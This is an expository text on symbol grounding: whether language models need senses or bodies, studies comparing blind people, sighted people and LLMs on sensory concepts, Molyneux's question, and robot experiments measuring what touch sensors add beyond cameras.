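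This is a good description of how text-only models depend on people, but it is less convincing about robots. When a robot points its camera at a snowdrift, light from the snow produces the pixels without anyone describing it. The human eye also turns light into signals before the brain can use it. Floridi and colleagues would answer that people experience the world and don't merely process representations of it. If that is the crucial difference, the argument is about consciousness, and giving a machine a camera would not settle it. They acknowledge that philosophers still disagree about whether sufficiently sophisticated sensing and movement could ground a machine's symbols.

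Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "grounding". The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five kinds, including sensorimotor grounding, a connection to perception and movement, and referential grounding, in which an internal state picks out a particular thing in the world. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports their argument that language models can have referential grounding without a body. Someone could accept this argument and still agree with Harnad that such a model lacks sensorimotor grounding.

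The word "understanding" is also ambiguous. In his debate slides *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguished behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He thought the language models of the time might do the first without the second, and that any further question about whether they "really" understood would at some point become a question about words.

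### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree with Harnad that symbols need grounding, but argue that a machine can ground them without a body. They define intelligence by four properties and ask what each requires.

| Property | What it requires | Whether it needs grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | A ranking of situations from worse to better | Yes, because symbols alone come in no such order |
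| Prediction | Patterns in earlier signals | No, as language models show |
| Understanding of causes | Acting and observing what changes | Yes, in an environment with consistent rules |
| Learning from experience | A way to value results and a way to get better ones | Yes, because the values must come from outside the symbols |

The table does not include a body. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent on the internet that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, checks which work pays best and does more of it. A human helper transfers money and passes the checks websites use to block automated visitors, but contributes no ideas. Claudius, the vending agent in Anthropic's offices, is a similar but less successful real agent.

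Ma and Narayanan chose the four properties by examining five published definitions of intelligence, and argue that anything with all four would satisfy every definition. This supports their claim about bodies fairly well, because if the four properties are enough for intelligence and a program can have them all, intelligence doesn't require a body.

Ma and Narayanan's claim that intelligence requires grounding is less secure, because properties that are sufficient for intelligence may not all be necessary for it. They add that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five definitions, but a system might combine prediction with an ability not on their list. Chalmers's pure thinker proves theorems without any environment to act in, so it does not count as an agent by their definition. Yet many people would call a machine that proved new theorems intelligent.

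Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions of intelligence could lead to other conclusions. Someone who thinks intelligence includes catching a ball or judging whether a shelf will hold will give the body a larger role, as will theorists who tie thought to movement. Ma and Narayanan reply that a machine can be intelligent without physical intuition. They think a program could in principle acquire it from recordings, since some programs have learned about gravity from images alone, but they concede that this would be extremely inefficient. They even expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in machines with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital environment is so hard to build.

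Feedback from a digital environment also probably can't ground every word. It works well for words about software, such as "file", and perhaps for "money" too. An agent that sees its bank balance rise after a sale has about as much contact with money as its owner, who sees the same number on a screen. But a program that prints the word "tiger" gets feedback only about printing.

Critics also object that digital environments contain too little information compared with the physical world. Ma and Narayanan consider this limit practical rather than fundamental. They cite a theorem that a continuous signal can be fully recovered from separate measurements taken at more than twice its highest frequency. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so the 44,100 measurements per second on a compact disc are enough. A machine could therefore receive everything a person can hear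 in a tiger's roar, but this doesn't help an agent whose environment consists of code and bank balances. Grounding seems to vary in degree and by subject, so a system can be well grounded in software but poorly grounded in zoology.

A body should matter least in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours in September 2026 to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents had no contact with fluids and could only run code and read saved web pages. This is strong evidence that very hard abstract work doesn't require a body, but it isn't a clean test of thought without senses, because developers now train models on pictures too. GPT-6 Astra, which put the proof into a form that a computer could check, learned from more than a billion images, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU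 AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*.

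## What can be learned about a sense one does not have

Chalmers accepts that a being without sight could not fully grasp "red". It might still know a great deal about red things, and researchers can measure how much. They ask the same questions of people who have a sense and of people or machines that lack it, then compare the answers. The philosopher John Locke expected a large difference. He reasoned that a blind person who had learned to call marigolds yellow might think "yellow" described how the flowers feel.

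### What people born blind know about appearance

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Squaring these correlations shows that the two groups' results shared about 66%, 59% and 12% of their variation.

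Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, rather than remembering what sighted people tell them. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions, they should know most about colour, which is by far the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, whereas their descriptions of the shape piles were long and varied. Yet blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour.

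The disagreements fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, like other fish, while most sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

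Locke offers a different explanation for the result on colour. Blind people know shapes by touch, so the word "round" connects to something they have felt, but they have no such experience for "white". Kim and colleagues cannot fully rule out this explanation.

However, blind people understand a good deal about colour in general. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people about the colours of familiar and invented objects. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar predictions about objects that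 nobody could have seen or remembered facts about, such as a green gem used for power on an imaginary island.

Bedny, the senior researcher on both projects, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts. Locke expected blind people to pick up facts about colour without much understanding, and Bedny thinks the evidence suggests the opposite.

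People born blind still have touch, hearing and a body, so their success doesn't show how much language can convey by itself. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues therefore tested a text-only version of GPT-4 alongside 19 blind and 59 sighted adults in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked the model and the adults to estimate how many colours various objects have. Some of the objects, such as a fairy tale book or fruit sweets, serve their purpose better if they are colourful, while others, such as an instruction manual or painkillers, do not.

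Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects like the fairy tale book than to their matched counterparts, like the manual. On average, a sighted participant's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind participant's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated with an individual person's, blind or sighted, at about 0.5 on average. The researchers also compared how many more colours each group gave to one object in a pair than to the other. On this measure, GPT-4 correlated at 0.6 with the blind participants and only 0.23 with the sighted ones, and the second correlation could be due to chance.

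The explanations differed too. A blind participant said colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 cited the colours of most manuals "I've seen", although it had never seen one. It had learned from people who describe what they have seen, so its claims about how it knows something are poor evidence of where that knowledge came from.

### Molyneux's question

A person can know a lot about what a sense reveals and still be unable to use that knowledge after gaining the sense. In 1688 the Irish scholar William Molyneux asked Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if he gained his sight. Both men thought he could not.

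The question was hard to test because few people gain sight after being blind from birth, and doctors in rich countries usually treat curable blindness in infancy. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues reported a test with five young people in India, aged 8 to 17, who had just had surgery to treat blindness from birth. The researchers used pairs of objects that resembled large toy building blocks. They presented one object, then presented it again with a different one, and the child had to pick the match.

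The children were right 98% of the time when they felt both the sample and the choices, and 92% of the time when they saw both, so their new eyesight was good enough to distinguish the blocks. But when they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports Molyneux and Locke. However, when the researchers retested some of the children after as little as five days of ordinary seeing, they did much better, without any training on the task.

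The philosopher John Schwenkler objects that the children may not yet have seen the blocks as solid shapes. They could have matched one block they saw with another by comparing details, such as a corner or a patch of shadow, which would not have helped them find a block they had only felt. If so, the test shows that people see shape poorly when their sight has just been restored, and Molyneux's question remains open. Either way, the children could not immediately recognize by sight the shapes they knew by touch, but they learned to with very little experience.

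### Words rated by people and by models

Language models can be tested on far more words than any blind volunteer would agree to rate. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and a third set covered movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human raters.

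People do not agree perfectly with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared a model's agreement with people to the agreement between two people. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Type of rating | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General, such as pleasantness or size | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory, such as smell or touch | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
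| Movement, such as hand or foot | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the research, reports correlations above 0.9 for pleasantness for both OpenAI models. For foot and leg movements, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is the weakest area either because people seldom describe their movements in writing or because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings can't show which explanation is right. More detailed writing about movement would help if the first is right, but not much if the second is.

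GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. To test whether images helped, the researchers measured how closely each kind of rating is related to sight in people. For example, how easy something is to imagine is closely related to sight, while taste is hardly related to it. The ratings most closely related to sight improved most. The relation to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. On the visual rating itself, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5.

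This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and the companies had published few details of the training. GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, is a counterexample. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found that its visual ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's, the worst result among the 11 senses and movements tested.

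### Describing a word and rating it

In a rating task, the researcher names the feature the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested what models mention when no feature is named. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. People had already done the same task. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

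Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. The researchers calculated the share of answers in each category for each noun. For each category, they correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. This tests whether models give each kind of answer for the same nouns as people do. A model could mention sights and sounds as often as people do overall and still score 0 because it mentioned them for "theory" when people mentioned them for "adventure".

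The best model scored about 0.37. The researchers estimate that two separate groups of people would score 0.97. All the models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Larger and newer models did no better. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, came first, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

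A second experiment, with different words and categories, had a similar result. The best model score on abstract words was 0.36, while people scored about 0.91. Models did better on concrete words, scoring between 0.29 and 0.53, but people again scored above 0.9. This casts doubt on Chlapanis and colleagues' view that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

The models did much better when the researchers named the features. The models rated how strongly 751 nouns related to each of 14 features, such as colour, sound, emotion and morality. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling at about 0.89 in their main text but at 0.78 in an appendix, and the lower figure would put the model almost level with people. Older models were weak on sensory ratings, but most of the leading models reached correlations of 0.8 or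 more on them. The models were still weak on movement, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12.

The contrast suggests that the models have much of the relevant information but do not mention it as people do. A model that can rate how strongly "justice" relates to emotion may still describe it with words like "law" and "court". Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small Gemma models and found patterns of activity that track several of the features, so the information is present during free description too. Strengthening the pattern for inner states made one model mention them more often.

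*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a similar result in blind people. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables correctly, but they did not use colour when sorting the same items into groups. Knowing that a banana is yellow apparently had little to do with how they thought about bananas.

Part of the gap may come from the method. The human ceiling is demanding because it is based on groups of people, and averaging removes individual quirks. The researchers ran each model ten times, which is more like asking one person ten times. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, though this can't explain the result of the second. Developers also train assistants to be informative, which may encourage dictionary-like answers. These factors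 seem unlikely to account for the whole difference between 0.37 and 0.97, but they make it harder to say how much of it comes from a lack of senses.

### Whether pictures help

Comparing a text model with an image model built on top of it is a better test of what images add than comparing two unrelated models. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models, including several such pairs. Their main test has 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, all in words, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

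People averaged 86%, while the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 69%. In the four pairs given this test, the image model always did better than the text model it came from, but by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never tasted anything, but it scored 92% on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, such as which food is least likely to be bitter. Graduate students scored 88%. But no model scored above 61% on questions about sight, where the students scored 85%, even though sight was the only one of the five senses for which many of the models had any training data beyond text.

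This is probably because the visual questions demand more reasoning. Many of them involve folding a rectangle, turning a numeral or moving a limb, and the models did worst on these. A question about bitter foods requires only comparing familiar facts. Yang and colleagues designed the questions so that people could answer them by imagining the situation, and a person who is unsure where her elbows go when she puts her hands behind her back can try it and check. The models had to work out the answer from written descriptions, which rarely mention the position of people's elbows.

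Yang and colleagues blame the training data, which mostly pairs still pictures with captions. A caption such as "a man waiting for a bus" gives no information about what would happen if he turned round. The low gain is therefore stronger evidence against this way of using pictures than against the value of sight itself. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones that reason step by step may do much better on the folding and turning questions.

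The ratings collected by Chlapanis and colleagues also suggest that pictures matter less than Xu and colleagues' comparison implied. On sensory features, the ratings from Alibaba's text model Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.81 with people's, compared with 0.30 for Qwen3-VL 8B, an image model of the same size. This shows that a model can give human-like sensory ratings without pictures, but not that pictures do harm, since the two models also differ in other training.

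### Facts, associations and action

A test of sensory knowledge may measure stored facts, human-like associations or the ability to act on the knowledge, and a good score on one kind of test does not guarantee a good score on another.

Language conveys facts more easily than anything else, at least when people state them. The questions about bitter food and rough fruit mostly test facts, and a text-only model can do well on them. Blind people who don't know that bananas are yellow are also missing a fact, even if they understand why two bananas would be the same color.

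Associations concern which features go with a thing and how strongly. For instance, sighted people judge red to be heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind since early in life do too, though less strongly. Language or the other senses can evidently pass on part of such an association.

A model can also acquire human-like associations without acquiring a sense. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. The correlation between its ratings and people's then rose above 0.8 for seven of the 11 senses and movements. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ratings, so it had learned more than a list of words. But training on questions and answers left the ratings no better for five of the 11. The model had received only numbers, and it had no more experience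 of smell or touch than before. A high correlation with people's ratings therefore can't show that a machine has anything like their experience. A machine can still be useful if the correlation is low, since one with a camera can separate ripe tomatoes from green ones whether or not it associates red with weight.

None of the tests on models measured action. The movement ratings come closest, but they measure only how much a word involves the hands or feet. The children in the test of Molyneux's question had to use what they knew, and at first they could not find by sight a block they knew by touch. A language model may have learned that a jar's lid unscrews anticlockwise, and it may give "jar" the same rating for hand movements as people do. To open the jar, a robot also has to choose how hard to grip and detect when the lid begins to slip.

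## What cameras and touch sensors each let a robot learn

A camera may record the same picture whether or not a robot's fingers are slipping on the lid of a jar. A robot can't learn to respond to a difference that none of its sensors detect. In simple cases, engineers can calculate how much worse a robot performs without a given sense, and in 2026 several groups measured this by training the same robot with and without touch.

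### A sensor as a function

*Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) treats a sensor as a function,

y = h(x)

where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings and y is the reading. Many states usually produce the same reading. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) gives the example of a proximity sensor that outputs "true" within five centimetres of a wall and "false" everywhere else. A robot with only this sensor can't distinguish a wall one centimetre away from a wall four centimetres away. Whenever h(x₁) = h(x₂), a policy that depends only on y receives the same input in both states, so it chooses the same action, or the same mixture of actions if it chooses partly at random.

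Suppose a robot has to push a plug into a socket. When the plug reaches the socket, it is aligned 60% of the time and one millimetre too far to the left the other 40%. The robot can push straight in, which works only if the plug is aligned, or move the plug one millimetre to the right and then push, which works only if it was off. The robot's fingers hide the prongs, so the camera gives the same picture in both cases. If the robot pushes straight in with probability q, its chance of success is

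0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The highest value is 60%, when q is 1 and the robot always pushes straight in. A larger neural network or a million more demonstrations would not raise this limit, because they could only change q.

Now add a touch sensor that registers how the plug presses against the fingers. If its reading always separates the two states, the robot can succeed every time. If the reading is right 90% of the time, the robot can succeed 90% of the time by following it. If the reading is right only 55% of the time, the robot does better to ignore it and keep pushing straight in. In this example, the best possible success rate is

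the larger of p and a

where p is the probability of the more common state and a is the accuracy of the touch sensor. The same 90% sensor therefore adds 30 percentage points when the plug is aligned 60% of the time, and nothing when it is aligned 95% of the time.

The limit applies only if no other clue lets the robot tell the states apart. Sensors in the robot's joints might register that the plug has stopped a few millimetres short. The robot could also push once, see on camera that the plug is still sticking out, and try the other action.

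*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calculates limits of this kind for tasks with far more states. The limits hold for every policy, however it is trained and however much computing power it uses. The calculation uses the best result a robot could get with no sensor and the amount of information the reading carries about the state. For the camera in the plug example, the formula gives exactly 60%. For the touch sensor that is right 90% of the time, it gives about 96%, although the best policy achieves only 90%. The formula can therefore give a limit higher than any policy can reach, but it can also show that a sensor is inadequate before anyone has trained a robot to use it. The paper mentions self-driving cars as a motivation. Tesla favours cameras alone and Waymo uses more kinds of sensor, and it would be useful to know whether cameras alone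 set a minimum collision rate that no software could improve on.

In a simulated picking task in *TacGen* (2026), adding touch helped far more than enlarging the network. With the same demonstrations and amount of training, a policy with vision alone succeeded 24.6% of the time, and one with vision and touch succeeded 97.9% of the time. Making the vision-only network eight times as wide and training it for twice as long raised its success rate only to 27.9%.

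*TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the problem on real robots, with weight as the hidden state. The robot had to pick up a can that looked the same whether it was empty or full of marbles. Policies without touch tended to close the gripper to an average width, while those with touch learned a different width for each weight. Averaged over six touch sensors, success rose only from 69% to 78%. The gain was probably modest because a single grip can often lift both cans, whereas in the plug example no single movement works in both states.

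### How the sensors work

A camera's lens focuses light onto a grid of detectors, which record how much red, green and blue light reaches each point. A robot's policy often receives a reduced picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The picture shows the whole workspace before the robot touches anything, which no touch sensor can do. It doesn't measure weight or force, and it leaves out whatever the robot's own fingers hide. If the picture covers half a metre, each pixel covers more than two millimetres, so moving a plug by one millimetre barely changes the picture. A camera on the robot's wrist gets a closer view, but the fingers can still block it.

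A pressure array measures force directly. *LuxTac* (2026) describes it as a thin film, whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, between two layers of electrodes that cross at right angles. Each crossing measures pressure at one point, so the array produces a grid of readings. *FlexiTac* (Huang and Li, 2026) presents a cheap, open design that sends its readings to a computer 100 times a second. Arrays like this usually miss sideways force, such as the drag of an object starting to slip from the grip. Their readings can also drift. When Zorin and colleagues repeatedly pressed and released a FlexiTac pad for an hour, its reading at rest gradually changed.

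GelSight, a touch sensor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a camera behind a pad of soft gel. An object that presses into the gel leaves its shape, and small lights shining from different directions make the dents easier to detect in the picture. Yuan, Dong and Adelson (2017), in *GelSight*, explain that the sensor basically measures shape, while traditional touch sensors measure force. Software infers force and slip from how far the gel has moved inward and sideways. The camera needs some distance from the gel, which makes the sensor thick, and its pictures give the policy much more data to process. Like a pressure array, GelSight provides no information about an object until they touch.

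Zorin and colleagues compared a pressure array and a camera-based sensor with cheaper and simpler devices, including these four.

| Sensor | Measuring points | Readings per second | Price | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiTac pressure array | 384 | 20 to 100 | $35 | Sideways force |
| Daimon camera-based sensor | 76,800 | 60 or 120 | $965 | Little at the contact, but it is rigid and bulky |
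| eFlesh, which tracks small magnets in a soft pad | 5 | 100 | $35 | Fine spatial detail |
| Contact microphone | 1 | 44,100 | $27 | Position and steady force |

When a robot had to turn a container on a table without lifting it, the most detailed touch sensor, which cost $965, raised success from 20% to 70%, while a single $5 pressure pad reached 80%. In a plug-insertion task, touch raised success from 10% to 30% with the pressure array, from 20% to 70% with the microphone and from 30% to 70% with the magnetic sensor. A plug scraping along a socket produces vibration and sideways force, which the pressure array does not measure well. Each rate comes from only ten trials, so only the large differences mean much.

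Detail matters more in some other tasks. In *SimpleTouch*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a camera-based touch sensor's output a policy received in four simulated tasks. The average success rate was 39.0% without touch, 57.5% with only one summary of each touch picture, and 74.3% with the full spatial detail. Detail helped most in putting down a bottle and inserting a tube or a peg, where the robot has to respond to the exact location of the contact.

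### The Toyota experiments

The most direct comparison of cameras and touch on a real robot is *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, November 2026), a study of 1,000 trials from the Toyota Research Institute. The researchers trained a robot arm by imitation, using about 200 successful demonstrations for each of six kinds of task. One camera showed the scene, a second gave a view from the robot's position, and a third was on the wrist. Each of the gripper's two fingers had a FlexiTac touch-sensor array.

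For three of the tasks, the researchers trained and tested the robot with every combination of the wrist camera and touch sensors on or off. For the other tasks, they left the wrist camera on and varied only touch. The other two cameras were always on. Within each task, they used the same demonstrations, type of policy and training settings.

| Task | Wrist camera | Success without touch | Success with touch |
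|---|---|---|---|
| Place a block with little clearance | On | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Place a rigid block in a box | On | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Place a sponge in a box without squashing it | On | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Put a straw through a cup lid | On | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Take a marker pen out of an opaque bag | Off | 21.7% | 81.7% |
| Take a marker pen out of an opaque bag | On | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Insert a plug | Off | 15.0% | 46.7% |
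| Insert a plug | On | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | Off | 21.7% | 71.7% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | On | 46.7% | 65.0% |

Touch helped most with the opaque bag, which hid both the pen and the robot's fingers from the two cameras not on its wrist. With no wrist camera and the pen at the far right of the bag, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with touch and none of 20 without it.

With the rigid block, the robot failed in 10 of 25 trials both with and without touch. The cameras could show where the block and the box were, and a rigid block, unlike a sponge, does not need a careful grip. The equal failure rates suggest that these failures had some cause other than a lack of information about contact. With so few trials, though, the study could have missed a small benefit from touch. The improvements with the sponge and the tight-fitting block were also too small to rule out chance.

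Touch can help even when the target is in plain view. The cameras could show the hole in the cup lid, but touch still raised success with the straw by 21.7 percentage points. In the whiteboard task without the wrist camera, the robot picked up the eraser in 48 of 60 trials with touch and 23 of 60 without it. Once it had the eraser, it wiped the board successfully in 43 of those 48 trials with touch and 13 of the 23 without.

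A robot with touch and no wrist camera also did better than one with a wrist camera and no touch, by 81.7% to 50.0% with the bag, 71.7% to 46.7% with the whiteboard and 46.7% to 33.3% with the plug. The difference for the plug could be due to chance. This doesn't show that touch can replace sight altogether, because the other two cameras still guided the arm to the right place.

Surprisingly, a robot with touch sometimes did worse when it also had a wrist camera. Its success rate fell from 81.7% to 71.7% with the bag and from 71.7% to 65.0% with the whiteboard, although it rose slightly with the plug. The entire drop with the bag came from trials with the pen at the far right, where successes fell from 15 to 9 out of 20. In the other positions, the robot succeeded in 34 of 40 trials with or without the camera.

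Yang and colleagues at Toyota do not know the reason. Neither drop is statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. They trained each policy only once, and a second run might have given a different result. They also used only one robot, one type of touch sensor and one learning method, so the sizes of all these effects could differ with other setups.

### When an extra sensor does harm

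In theory, an extra sensor can't lower the best possible success rate, because a policy can ignore it. But a policy that learns from only a few hundred demonstrations may not learn to ignore it. Luu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ManiFeel*, found an example in simulation. A robot had to find and lift a battery inside a closed container that blocked its only external camera's view. It succeeded 42.9% of the time with the camera alone, 63.5% with touch alone, and 55.6% with both. Each figure is an average over 1,500 tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The result makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the drops in the Toyota experiments were real.

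Adding touch can also lower a robot's success rate when a camera already provides what the robot needs. In a simulated gear assembly task, Luu and colleagues found that adding touch to vision cut success from 43.7% to 22.0%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a robot hand and arm whose success rate fell from 95% to 82% when developers added touch to the policy controlling both, although the same touch data had helped a policy that controlled only the hand. *Physical AI* concludes that touch helps when the next action depends on a contact that vision cannot resolve, but tends to hurt when the policy is mostly choosing where to reach.

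One remedy is to give the policy touch readings only during contact, because before contact they contain mostly noise and drift. *TacVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) blocked the readings until enough points on the touch sensor array registered pressure. The robot picked objects out of a box in 14 of 20 trials, while a similar system without touch succeeded in 2 of 20.

Improving how a robot combines its senses can matter more than touch itself. *ForeTac-VLA* (Tao, Li and Wang, 2026) started with a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from pictures and a written instruction. It tested several versions of the model on four real tasks, such as unscrewing a cap and handling fragile chips, with 80 trials per version.

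- Without touch, the model succeeded 58.75% of the time.
- With the touch readings simply added to its other inputs, it succeeded 68.75% of the time.
- With a mechanism that let it relate the touch readings to the pictures and the instruction, it reached 80%.
- The full system reached 95%. In this version, the pictures also influenced how the model processed touch and the reverse, and the model predicted how the pressure would change over the next third of a second.

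The last three versions had the same touch sensors. Adding touch raised the score by 10 percentage points, and using it better raised it by another 26.25. A low score for a robot with touch may therefore be due more to its software than to its sensors. *τ* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. ForceVLA, an earlier system designed for tasks with a lot of contact, aligned a plug with its socket in 85% of trials but never pushed it in.

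### Touch in training only

Touch sensors add cost and need maintenance, so it would be convenient to use them only during training. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (November 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tried this with a method called TacitTouch. Their "teacher" was a SimpleTouch policy that had learned to use both cameras and touch. They trained a "student" that received the same pictures, instructions and joint positions but no touch readings. The student learned to match the teacher's actions and the internal activity that produced them, while still learning from the original human demonstrations. After training, the researchers ran the student without the teacher or touch sensors.

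On four real tasks with 20 trials each, the student succeeded 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an ordinary vision-only robot and 76.25% for the teacher, which still had touch. The method worked much less well on some further simulated tasks.

| Task | Vision only | Touch in training only | Touch throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort balls (real) | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| Insert a USB plug (real) | 5% | 25% | 25% |
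| Wipe a board (real) | 65% | 85% | 90% |
| Move a chip (real) | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Pull out a key (simulated) | 36% | 42% | 62% |
| Grasp and classify an object (simulated) | 48% | 51% | 99% |
| Insert a peg into a hole (simulated) | 25% | 25% | 85% |

The plug example shows why the method has to fail in some cases. Suppose a teacher with perfect touch pushes straight in when the plug is aligned and moves it one millimetre first when it is not. The student receives identical pictures, 60% of them paired with one action and 40% with the other. If it learns the average action, it will move the plug 0.4 millimetres, which is wrong in both states. If it copies the teacher's proportions, choosing each action as often as the teacher does, it will succeed

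0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time, which is worse than always pushing straight in. No training method can get the student above 60%, because the student is still a function of the picture.

The student can benefit only if the contact has some visible effect. For example, a misaligned plug might tilt slightly, or a chip might bend a little when the grip is too tight. An ordinary vision-only robot could in principle learn to use these visible effects, but they may be hard to discover from 50 demonstrations. A teacher with touch responds to the contact consistently, so its actions show the student more clearly which visible details matter. People similarly use a familiar object's appearance to judge how hard to lift it before they feel its weight.

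Maps of the parts of the picture that most influenced the student fit this explanation, highlighting the surface texture of the balls, the USB socket and the place where the gripper's fingers meet the chip. But the researchers present these maps only as qualitative evidence, and they can't say why the student learned nothing useful about the peg and the hole. The pictures may contain no trace of the contact, or training may not have taught the student to detect it.

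In simulation, about a third of the improvement came from learning from a teacher at all, rather than from touch. A student whose teacher had no touch improved from 61.5% to 66.0%, while a student trained the same way by a teacher with touch reached 74.5%. The experiments on real robots had no such comparison, so some of the rise from 50% to 72.5% may also have come from learning from a teacher.

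### The shortage of touch data

Researchers have far fewer recordings of touch than pictures and videos. TacitTouch used 50 demonstrations for each task, ForeTac-VLA used 70, and Cheng and colleagues collected 100. People take photographs and put them online, but hardly anyone records what their fingertips feel. A robot has to make each recording by handling something, usually while a person guides it.

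Touch recordings are also harder to share. Photographs from different cameras look much alike, but a pressure array produces a small grid of forces and GelSight produces a picture of dented gel. Even sensors of the same design can differ. The Toyota researchers found that the baseline reading of their pads changed when they replaced one. Simulation can supply unlimited practice, but Zorin and colleagues warn that the readings of many touch sensors are hard to simulate accurately.

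As a result, developers usually train the large models behind robots on pictures, text and movements, and add touch at the end. Several groups are trying to collect more data from people. *OSMO* (2025) describes a glove that records touch while a person works, so a robot can learn from the recording. A robot trained this way to wipe a whiteboard erased about 72% of the marks on average. Versions without touch erased less, often because they pressed too lightly or lost their grip on the sponge.

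TacGen takes another approach and generates touch data from pictures. This could give a model useful general knowledge, such as that sponges are softer than bricks. But it can't distinguish the two states of the plug. If a program g computes the touch reading from the camera's reading h(x), the result g(h(x)) is the same for any two states that give the same picture. To add anything the camera missed, the touch data has to come from real contact or from a simulation that calculates the contact itself.

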